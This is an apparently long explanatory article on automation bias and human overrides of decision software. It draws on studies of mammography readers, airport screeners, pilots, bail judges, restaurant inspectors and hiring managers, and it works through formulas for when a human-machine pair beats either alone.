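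A change in the share of cases that the software clears is another useful warning sign, and a clinic can track it without knowing the correct answers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, the cases differed enough from the earlier test data that the cut-off needed recalibrating. A clinic that expects software to clear 60% of exams should investigate if the software starts clearing 70%.

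The more labor-intensive option is to keep one reader on every case, as MASAI did. In Córdoba, that would have meant 19,917 more readings, and the workload would have fallen by 32% instead of 64%. Most of the 11 cleared cancers had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers, so a single reader would probably have found about six of them. That is roughly 3,300 additional readings for each additional cancer found, compared with about 320 readings per cancer under standard double reading.

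## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Keeping a reader on every case protects patients only if the reader notices the software's mistakes. Every advisory design depends on this, because nobody else can catch a mistake before it affects the patient.

The machine can make two kinds of mistake, and the person may fail to catch either. If the machine flags a sound item and the person accepts the flag, the result is a false alarm. Psychologists call the person's mistake an error of commission. If the machine fails to flag a defect and the person overlooks it too, the result is a miss, and the person's mistake is called an error of omission.

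Missing a defect or rejecting a good part counts as automation bias only if the person would have done better without the machine. People make both errors when working alone too, so to measure automation bias, researchers need a group that judges the same items without advice. Several of the best-known studies had no such group.

### What a person and a machine miss together

The share of defects that gets past an advisory design is the sum of two parts:

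miss rate under advice = (machine's hit rate × share of right alarms the person dismisses) + (machine's miss rate × share of those defects the person also misses)

The machine in the invented example finds 90% of defects. Suppose the person dismisses 5% of its correct alarms and misses 60% of the defects it failed to flag. The pair then misses 4.5% of all defects because the person dismissed the alarm and 6% because neither noticed them, for a total of 10.5%. That is slightly worse than the machine alone, which misses 10%, but much better than the person alone, who misses 20%.

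If the person still missed only 20% of what the machine missed, the figure would be 6.5%. The pair misses fewer defects than the machine alone only if the person finds more unflagged defects than they lose by dismissing correct alarms. With these figures, the person has to find 45% of the unflagged defects to break even.

Automation bias may explain only part of the 60%. The defects that software misses may be faint ones that people also struggle to see. If people without advice missed half of them, the advice would account for only 10 of the 60 percentage points.

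### Missing what the machine missed

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or when they passed a marker on a map. For half the students, a computer aid announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

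Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events, so event difficulty can't explain the gap.

In the 1999 paper, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. The abstract's statement that the students without the aid outperformed the others is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, but people hardly ever made many of the errors it caused when they worked without it.

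Airport screeners seem to do reasonably well when software fails to flag a bomb. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested more than 110 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 X-ray images of cabin bags, and simulated explosives-detection software put a red frame around 48 of the 64 bombs (75%). The screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, depending on their group. Even if they found all 48 flagged bombs, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 that the software missed.

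The students with the aid caught 59% of the unannounced events, about the same as the screeners' rate for unflagged bombs. Students without an aid caught 97%. Huegli and colleagues had no group working without software, so we can't tell whether screeners without it would have found nearly all the unflagged bombs or no more than they did with it.

An eye-tracking experiment by CASRA on newer software that highlights guns and knives could help fill this gap. The researchers want to know how much correct highlights help, whether detection suffers when the software misses a weapon, and whether screeners concentrate less when using it. CASRA has said it will share the results once it has analysed them.

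### Accepting a wrong verdict

The students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one or two of the 40 followed none, and 23% followed all six, although they could have caught the mistakes by glancing at the gauges or the map.

Radiologists also accept wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

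| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI bias may impair accuracy* (2023).

These figures probably overstate the harm. They compare right advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions improving the radiologists' answers. A wrong category also isn't always a missed cancer, since categories 1 and 2 both mean the radiologist sees nothing suspicious. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

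A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did include readings without advice. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with software and once without. On the scans where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 63% of readings without the software but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it was 63% both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment can't establish that experts are unaffected, but it gives some reason to doubt that wrong advice affects them as much as the mammogram study suggests.

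People might defer to an earlier verdict no matter who gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether it matters that the verdict came from a machine. They showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either a person or an AI. More than 1,300 Greek teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

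When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they thought the score came from an AI. When the score was too lenient, this belief made no detectable difference. If inspectors behave like these teachers, they will be especially reluctant to overrule software that wrongly rejects an item.

How easily a person can check the verdict also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse-gas reports. Each participant saw ten tables with a suggested value for each, and either accepted the value or flagged it as wrong. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had planted errors.

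Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors where they had to apply the rules for which emissions count to spot the mistake. On another table, the suggested value was correct, but confirming it required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants got it right.

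A person can check a number against a table in seconds, whereas applying a rule takes understanding. But Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so the scores may be low just because the task was hard.

### A wrong alarm that hides something else

An inspector can reject a wrong alarm and still miss a defect because of it. Huegli and colleagues tested this in their 2025 airport study. Their three groups differed only in where the software's 32 wrong alarms appeared. In the first group, they were all on harmless bags. In the second, they were all on bags that contained a gun or a knife, but the red frame surrounded something else. The third group had half of each.

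Screeners in the second and third groups detected knives about 8 percentage points less often than those in the first. In the second group, only half the knives were in bags with a misplaced frame. If the misplaced frames caused the whole drop, detection in those bags fell by about 16 points. Guns are easier to see, and the second group did not find significantly fewer of them.

The screeners recognised most of the misplaced frames as wrong. Time per image was about the same in every group, so they weren't simply rushing. As with the chocolate moulds, checking a marked area seems to have made people search everything else less effectively.

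The effect could be larger at a real checkpoint. In the second group, a wrong alarm always meant that a weapon was elsewhere in the bag, and attentive screeners could learn this. In practice, wrong alarms are nearly always on harmless bags, so a screener who has dismissed one has little reason to keep looking. Huegli and colleagues see this as another reason to send every flagged bag to a secondary search, where staff may also find the knife when they open the bag.

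### Why people miss the errors

Too much trust doesn't seem to explain why people miss the machine's errors. The students in the flight experiment thought that their aid announced only 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they trusted it too little, but they still relied on it too much. Huegli's screeners rated their trust in the software at about 3 out of 7 in all three groups, although the groups differed in how many knives they found. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes the same mismatch between trust and reliance among the Greek teachers.

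More specific beliefs predict errors better. Students who thought that the aid made them more accurate, or that it took over responsibility for the gauges, made more errors of both kinds. In the emissions experiment, people with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong values, and attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. But fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about attitudes, and sceptical people may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This had no meaningful effect on later answers, though participants who missed the early errors had no reason to lose trust.

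People may also accept the machine's verdict to save themselves the effort of checking. To test this, Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. These participants flagged fewer values, accepting more wrong ones but also rejecting fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). In signal detection terms, the extra work mainly raised their threshold for flagging a value. An employer who requires a written reason for every rejection may get the same result, which would be a problem where misses do much more harm than false alarms.

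Skitka tested how people decide when they don't need to check for conflicting evidence themselves. Seventy students read about a plane whose computer and gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. The students knew how reliable each source was, and they generally chose the more reliable one, whether or not it was the computer. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions because they don't look at the other evidence, rather than because they look at it and discount it. The choices were hypothetical, though, and a pilot in a real emergency has less time to compare how reliable the sources are.

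Anchoring may also play a part. People who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust it too little, even when they know it is unreliable. This would fit the mammogram study, where a suggested BI-RADS category could shift an answer along the scale. It can't explain why the students missed unannounced events, because they had no suggestion to start from. It also can't explain why the teachers deferred more to AI, because both groups started from the same wrong score. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of that effect to beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility, but they measured those beliefs and did not vary them.

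People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop working with it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes their earlier experiment, in which this happened to people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical diagnosis. They no longer had its suggestions to anchor on, so they had apparently learned a wrong rule.

Finally, the machine may divert attention. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. The students had a competing task, although those with the aid did no better at it. Misplaced frames divert attention within a single image. But the people checking emissions figures had only one table to look at and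 still accepted many errors.

Several causes may operate at once. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists who changed a category after seeing an AI's output said the output had helped them see something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When trainees changed only how confident they felt, trust was the main reason.

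### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test all of these explanations together if everyone inspected the same images. The software would make planted errors of both kinds, and one group would work without it. For everyone else, the researchers would independently vary three things:

- whether participants believe that the verdicts come from tested software or from a random draw
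- whether the evidence needed to check a verdict is already on the screen or takes an extra step to open
- whether participants have a second task to do at the same time

An eye tracker would record whether participants looked at the defects they missed.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | People accept fewer wrong verdicts when they think the verdicts are random |
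| Anchoring | Verdicts that people think are random still pull their answers |
| Saved effort | People make fewer errors when the evidence is already on the screen |
| Diverted attention | People make fewer errors without the second task, and those who miss a defect have usually not looked at it |
| A hard task | The group without software makes the same errors |

This design needs eight groups with software and at least one without. Beck and colleagues filled eight groups by recruiting online, but it would be hard to recruit that many radiologists or screeners. Volunteers could do the full experiment first, and a smaller number of professionals could then repeat the comparisons that mattered.

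### Warnings, training and accountability

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute had participants classify pictures of tissue samples for an invented disease. People who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. In a second experiment, people also picked up less of the AI's bias after a general warning about AI errors.

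A third experiment added a group without AI. The warning again helped somewhat, but even with it, people using AI made more errors than people who worked alone. This doesn't mean that AI advice is generally harmful, because the researchers deliberately used a biased AI and people can do this kind of task well without help.

Results from medicine are less encouraging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even though they knew the system was unreliable. A warning can also make people reject good advice, so a fair test has to count both kinds of error.

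Skitka compared several remedies in a second flight experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs and all had the computer aid. One group heard that they could check its instructions, another that they must check them, and a third that people tend to rely too much on such aids and make two particular kinds of error. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

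Only the explanation of the two errors helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who had to check and 3.84 for those who could check but didn't have to. The word "Verify" had no effect. A second person didn't help either, perhaps because the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve.

None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. In inspection, these omission errors are the ones that let defects through. Telling people to check the machine's alarms doesn't help when there is no alarm. They would also need to be told to search every item themselves, and be given time to do it.

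Employers can also try to make people feel responsible for the result. A review of 74 studies, summarised by Ethical Psychology (2026), lists emphasising accountability among the measures that reduce automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a flight simulator that they would be accountable, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

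In the emissions experiment, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect either. A larger bonus might have worked, but it wouldn't have helped participants who didn't understand the rule they had to apply.

Asking people whether they checked is also unreliable. The pilots in the accountability study tended to "remember" instrument readings that they would have expected but that weren't there. An employer can test whether inspectors check the machine by planting some errors and counting how many they catch.

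### Evidence for and against each option

The review of 74 studies also lists changes to the software, such as giving people information instead of a recommendation. One version, called evaluative AI, presents arguments for and against several possible answers and lets the person choose.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people who reported illegal posts on a simulated social media site. Participants chose which provision of German law a post broke. One group worked without AI. The second saw one recommended provision with a short reason. The third could read arguments for and against each of several provisions, with none selected in advance. Everyone saw 12 posts, two of them illegal. The AI's help was correct for one illegal post and contained a planted error for the other.

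When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than people who saw one recommendation. When they chose wrongly, their answers tended to be closer to the right one, especially if the AI's error was a plausible provision or one that was too broad. People decided faster with a single recommendation when it was correct. However, the single recommendation didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse than those of people without AI.

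The results have more than one possible explanation. Because nothing was selected in advance, people had no single answer to anchor on. They could also see the opposing evidence, like the students who read about the two engines. Each participant saw only one planted error, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep reading both sides after weeks of mostly correct advice.

The approach suits cases where someone has already found the thing to be judged. Software could list reasons why a mark on a casting may be a crack and reasons why it may be a scratch, and the inspector could look at the mark and decide. But the software can't list evidence about a crack it hasn't detected. For the inspector to find those cracks, the software would have to point out areas it hadn't examined well, such as shadowed parts of the image, or the inspector would have to search the whole casting before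 seeing the software's output.

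## When people overrule the machine, are they right?

An inspector who notices many of the machine's errors can still make the results worse, because people also overrule verdicts that were right. The power to override raises accuracy only if people correct more errors than they create:

change in accuracy = (machine's error rate × share of its errors corrected) − (machine's accuracy × share of its right verdicts overturned)

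Suppose a machine is right on 950 of 1,000 items. The person checking it corrects 60% of its errors but overturns 4% of its right verdicts. That fixes 30 errors and creates 38, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.2%. The person would break even by overturning about 3.2% of the right verdicts.

The more accurate the machine is, the fewer of its correct verdicts people can overturn before they do worse than the machine alone. With software as accurate as Siemens's, even someone who corrected every error could overturn only 2.6% of the correct verdicts before reaching that point. The workers who saw only a score overturned 6.5%.

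In a yes-or-no task, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides raise accuracy if more than half of them are right. But accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and an inspector cancels 400 alarms, 395 of which were false. Nearly 99% of those overrides were right, yet the five misses did as much harm as 500 false alarms, and the inspector prevented only 395. With the same weighting, an inspector who flags items the machine passed needs to be right only about once in 100 times to reduce total harm. An organisation should therefore count cancelled alarms and added flags separately.

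### Reasons for overruling

The best reason to overrule a machine is having relevant information that the machine didn't have. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) quote a manager at a city inspection department, who gives the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium. They get busier as the season approaches and may fall behind on hygiene, which software might not take into account.

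People may also accept the machine's assessment of the evidence but disagree with its threshold for acting. A judge who thinks the courts jail too many people before trial will release some defendants whom an algorithm recommends detaining, even if the judge considers its risk estimates accurate.

A less helpful reason is algorithm aversion, a term that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used in 2015 for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. As Glaeser and colleagues summarise this research, these people are more likely to prefer their own forecasts, even when the algorithm is more accurate overall. Experienced people seem especially prone to this. Later work suggests that part of the effect may be that people prefer their own opinion to any advice, whether from software or a colleague.

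Advice can also change how risky a decision is for the person who makes it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. A judge who follows such advice presumably has less to explain if the defendant commits another crime. Some judges may therefore follow or reject advice for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

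### Alarms that are usually false

People also dismiss alarms because most of the earlier ones were false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Doctors can develop the same habit when their prescribing software shows them many unimportant drug warnings.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested this with 122 airport screeners. Simulated software put red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether each bag contained a threat. The software came in three versions. The results in the table are from CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). An alarm counts as accepted if the screener then judged that the bag contained a threat.

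| Software | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were right | Share of alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the systems then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns match closely, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were good. Screeners could have produced this match by guessing, if they accepted alarms about as often as alarms were usually right, or by judging every alarm correctly, which would mean accepting all the right ones and none of the others.

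The screeners did better than chance, accepting correct alarms more often than false ones. With the first version, they cleared most of the false alarms and were left with about as many as the groups whose software raised far fewer. But they also dismissed about half the correct alarms on bare explosives, which are hard to recognise. They did much better on complete bombs, finding 79% to 88% of them across the three groups, even when the software found only 21%.

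Screeners therefore seem to override well when they can recognise the target themselves, and badly when they can't.

The problem is likely to be worse at an airport. Judging by the published rates, about 9% of the images in the experiment contained explosives. CASRA puts the figure at 1% to 2% at checkpoints, counting inserted test images and covert tests. At that prevalence, only about 4% to 8% of the first version's alarms would be correct, and 11% to 20% of the second's.

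CASRA suggests that screeners send every flagged bag to a secondary search if fewer than half of a system's alarms are right. By the calculation above, that applies to both versions. CASRA thinks an airport could probably search 5% of bags without extra staff, but that searching 20% would be impractical. Reducing false alarms may therefore help more than asking screeners to take each alarm seriously, provided it doesn't make the software miss too many more threats. CASRA reported in 2021 that some newer systems already found over 80% of explosives with false-alarm rates below 10%.

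### Keeping a first answer

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) seems to show that people reject good advice much more often than they follow bad advice. The researchers asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task three years earlier.

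Participants had seven or ten seconds to give a first answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see every feature they needed.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
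| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The comparison between 3.9% and 44.4% is misleading. Both percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, although the advice was wrong in only about half of them. The last row is based only on the rounds with wrong advice, which is more natural and roughly doubles the rate of following wrong advice.

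The figure for rejected advice has a bigger problem, because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who identified a plane correctly and kept that answer after receiving matching advice therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. The number of rounds fits this reading, since 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of them, would give about 519. Measuring real rejections would require the share of participants who kept a wrong answer after AI advice contradicted it.

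The experiment suggests that people's reluctance to switch had little to do with the adviser being a machine. Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, while the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1% respectively. The difference was not statistically significant in either group.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Trusting a well-tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, but in this experiment the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so both kinds of adviser were right about half the time. People who could identify most planes unaided were usually better off ignoring the advice.

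### Judging an override without seeing the alternative

Researchers know the right answer in an experiment, but at work an override often prevents anyone from finding it out. If an inspector skips a restaurant that an algorithm recommended inspecting, nobody learns how dirty its kitchen was that day.

Glaeser and colleagues studied a pilot run by a large US city in early 2016. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then mixed their choices with those of two algorithms and gave each inspector a list in random order. One algorithm used only the average number of past violations at each restaurant, and the other added data from the review site Yelp. The city asked inspectors to work down the list, but they could depart from it.

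Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27% of those that only one algorithm had ranked there and 29% of those that only the other had. Yet the algorithms' choices had more violations. Restaurants chosen by inspectors alone averaged 6.8 points on the city's scale, and those chosen by either algorithm averaged about five points more. One serious violation, such as inadequate refrigeration, scores five points.

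These averages cover only restaurants that someone inspected. If inspectors had visited just the worst of the algorithms' choices, the algorithms would look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign in the rankings that inspectors had favored high-ranked restaurants on the algorithms' lists. But an inspector might know something about a restaurant that its rank doesn't reflect, and the researchers acknowledge that the unvisited restaurants may have been much cleaner.

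Overruling the algorithms did not clearly help inspectors meet goals other than finding violations, either. Inspectors most often cited distance as their reason, but an unvisited restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one they went to next. They also did not clearly do better at reaching overdue restaurants, popular ones or those with serious violations. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, reports that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve other goals, but without improving outcomes.

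Algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation, since the city never told inspectors that an algorithm had chosen the extra restaurants. They may have trusted their own rules of thumb. For example, they tended to choose older businesses. The restaurants they chose had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices.

Hiring poses a similar problem, because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired.

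The researchers couldn't judge any single exception, so they compared managers. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. But in data covering 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for applicants' test scores. Turnover matters in these jobs because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. In the firms with data on output, exceptions didn't bring in faster workers either.

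Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, which weakens their study. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, they counted the hire as an exception even though the manager had followed the test. Managers who recruited for less attractive jobs could therefore appear to overrule the test more often.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

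The legal aim was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks them by risk in the same order, would match that rate and could beat it only by choosing safer people to release.

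To work out the algorithm's rate, the researchers needed to know how often all the defendants below a given risk score would have committed misconduct if released. They couldn't observe this for the defendants whom judges had detained, so they used the court's rota. It assigned judges to cases more or less by chance, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were similar whichever judge they got.

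Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so misconduct rates among the people they released were close to what they would have been if everyone below that score had been released. To estimate that figure, the researchers compared misconduct rates with release rates across all the judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of risk scores.

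Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and several variants of their method gave similar results. The estimate depends heavily on the extrapolation. Without using the rota, and assuming the best or the worst about every detained defendant, one can say only that the share is somewhere between 0% and 98%.

When judges could override the algorithm, the misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm alone at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. But 10% beat the algorithm, which suggests that overrides can help if the right people make them.

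### What better judges did differently

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the court could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides. The two groups also had similar years of experience, but the weaker judges were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The stronger and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the same facts the first had used. The stronger judges beat this second algorithm, so they were probably drawing on useful information from other sources. The weaker judges did worse than it, which suggests that they were mostly adding noise.

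In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate about 12 percentage points lower two work periods later. The stronger judges showed no such pattern.

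Child-welfare workers also did well when they had relevant information that the software lacked. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers who answered calls about children who might be at risk and decided whether each case needed a closer look. Software showed the workers a risk score, but some scores were wrong because of a fault in how it handled families' past contact with the agency.

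The researchers could calculate what the scores should have been, so they could check whether workers departed from wrong scores more often without knowing what later happened to each child. Workers generally did. They took up around 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores, and were more likely to do so if the correct score was higher. They were also more likely to override a "mandatory" recommendation to take up a case if the correct score would not have triggered it. There was no such clear pattern when the displayed score was too high but below the top risk group.

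This shows that the workers moved towards the corrected score, but not that their decisions were right for the children, since the corrected score could also be wrong. Still, the workers caught a real fault without knowing the correct score. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes this to their access to the correct information in the agency's records. If the agency had shown them only the score, they would have had little basis beyond the call itself for doubting it.

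The best sign of a useful override is that the inspector has relevant information the machine lacked. An inspector who rejects a verdict after seeing dust on the lens has a better reason than one who looked at the same image as the machine and disagrees. The second inspector may still be right, as screeners often were about complete bombs, but needs a record of being better than the machine at that kind of defect. The last bad case or a long run of false alarms is a poor reason to reject the current verdict.

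### Records that can tell good overrides from bad

An organisation that wants to know whether its overrides help should keep at least the following for every case, including those in which nobody overruled the machine:

- the machine's verdict and score, the threshold and the software version
- the person's verdict before seeing the advice, where the procedure allows one, and the final verdict
- any information behind an override that the machine did not have
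- who decided, and how the case reached that person
- what later proved to be true, and how anyone found out

Recording the first verdict matters because without it, someone who agrees with the advice can look like someone who ignored it, as with the West Point figures. Reasons are useful too, but the form should be short, because people in the experiment on emissions figures challenged the machine less often when they had to type in a correction.

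Even with good records, you may not be able to tell which people should be allowed to override the machine. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge on average, and most of their estimates for individual judges were still too imprecise to tell good judges from bad ones reliably. A small factory would do better to pool its inspectors' results and look at which kinds of override tend to be right.

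The outcomes of overruled verdicts are the hardest to get. A factory can obtain them by rechecking a random sample of cancelled alarms with a more accurate test. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, cancelling alarms stops being worthwhile when about one cancelled alarm in 100 hides a real defect. At that rate, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the inspectors' cancellations are worthwhile. A court can hardly release a random sample of the people its judges have detained, but it can keep assigning judges by rota and record which judge decided each case.

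## Do a person and a machine together beat the better of the two?

If an inspector's overrides correct more errors than they introduce, the inspector and the machine together make fewer errors than the machine alone. For a team gain, they must also make fewer errors than the inspector alone. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, a machine 90%, and the two together 86%. A study that compares the pair only with the person would report an improvement of six percentage points, even though letting the machine decide alone would have been four points more accurate.

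The comparison with the person alone is still useful where the law requires a person to decide, because the machine alone is not an option there. Anyone free to choose between the designs also needs the comparison with the machine alone.

### Rejecting if either flags, or only if both do

The simplest way to combine two verdicts is a fixed rule, such as rejecting an item if either the person or the machine flags it, or only if both do. In the invented example, 100 of 10,000 items are defective. If the two inspectors' errors are unrelated, both miss 20% × 10% = 2% of defects, and both flag 5% × 8% = 0.4% of sound items. The costs below count a false alarm as 1 unit.

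| Invented figures | Misses | False alarms | d′ | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20 | 495 | 2.49 | 695 | 2,495 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 792 | 2.69 | 892 | 1,792 |
| Reject if either flags | 2 | 1,247 | 3.20 | 1,267 | 1,447 |
| Reject only if both flag | 28 | 40 | 3.23 | 320 | 2,840 |

Rejecting an item if either inspector flags it gives a higher d′ than the person or the machine alone, and so does rejecting it only if both flag it. The first rule has the lowest cost when a miss costs 100 units, and the second has the lowest cost when a miss costs 10. If a miss costs between about 42 and 57 units, using the machine alone costs less than either rule.

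Workplaces often apply one of these rules without naming it. When an inspector looks only at items the machine has flagged and can cancel those flags, both must flag an item for the flag to stand. When an airport searches every bag flagged by the software or the screener, one flag is enough.

### Shared errors

Items that are difficult for inspectors tend to be difficult for machines too, so their errors overlap. Suppose the person misses 5 of the 10 defects that the machine misses, and both raise false alarms on the same 250 items. If their errors were unrelated, they would share only 2 misses and 40 false alarms.

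Rejecting an item if either the person or the machine flags it now gives 5 misses instead of 2, with 1,037 false alarms. Rejecting it only if both flag it gives 25 misses, and 250 false alarms instead of 40. The d′ falls to about 2.9 for the first rule and 2.6 for the second, so the second now separates good items from bad slightly less well than the machine alone. If the person missed all 10 of the defects that the machine missed, using the person's flags as well would add only false alarms.

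An employer can check for shared errors by having the person and the machine separately inspect the same set of known defects. If the person misses 20% of the defects, the machine misses 10%, and their errors are unrelated, about 2% of the defects should get past both. A much higher figure means that they tend to miss the same defects. One remedy is to give the machine a different kind of evidence. Glare can hide a crack from both an eye and a camera, but it doesn't affect an eddy-current probe.

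### The best a pair could do

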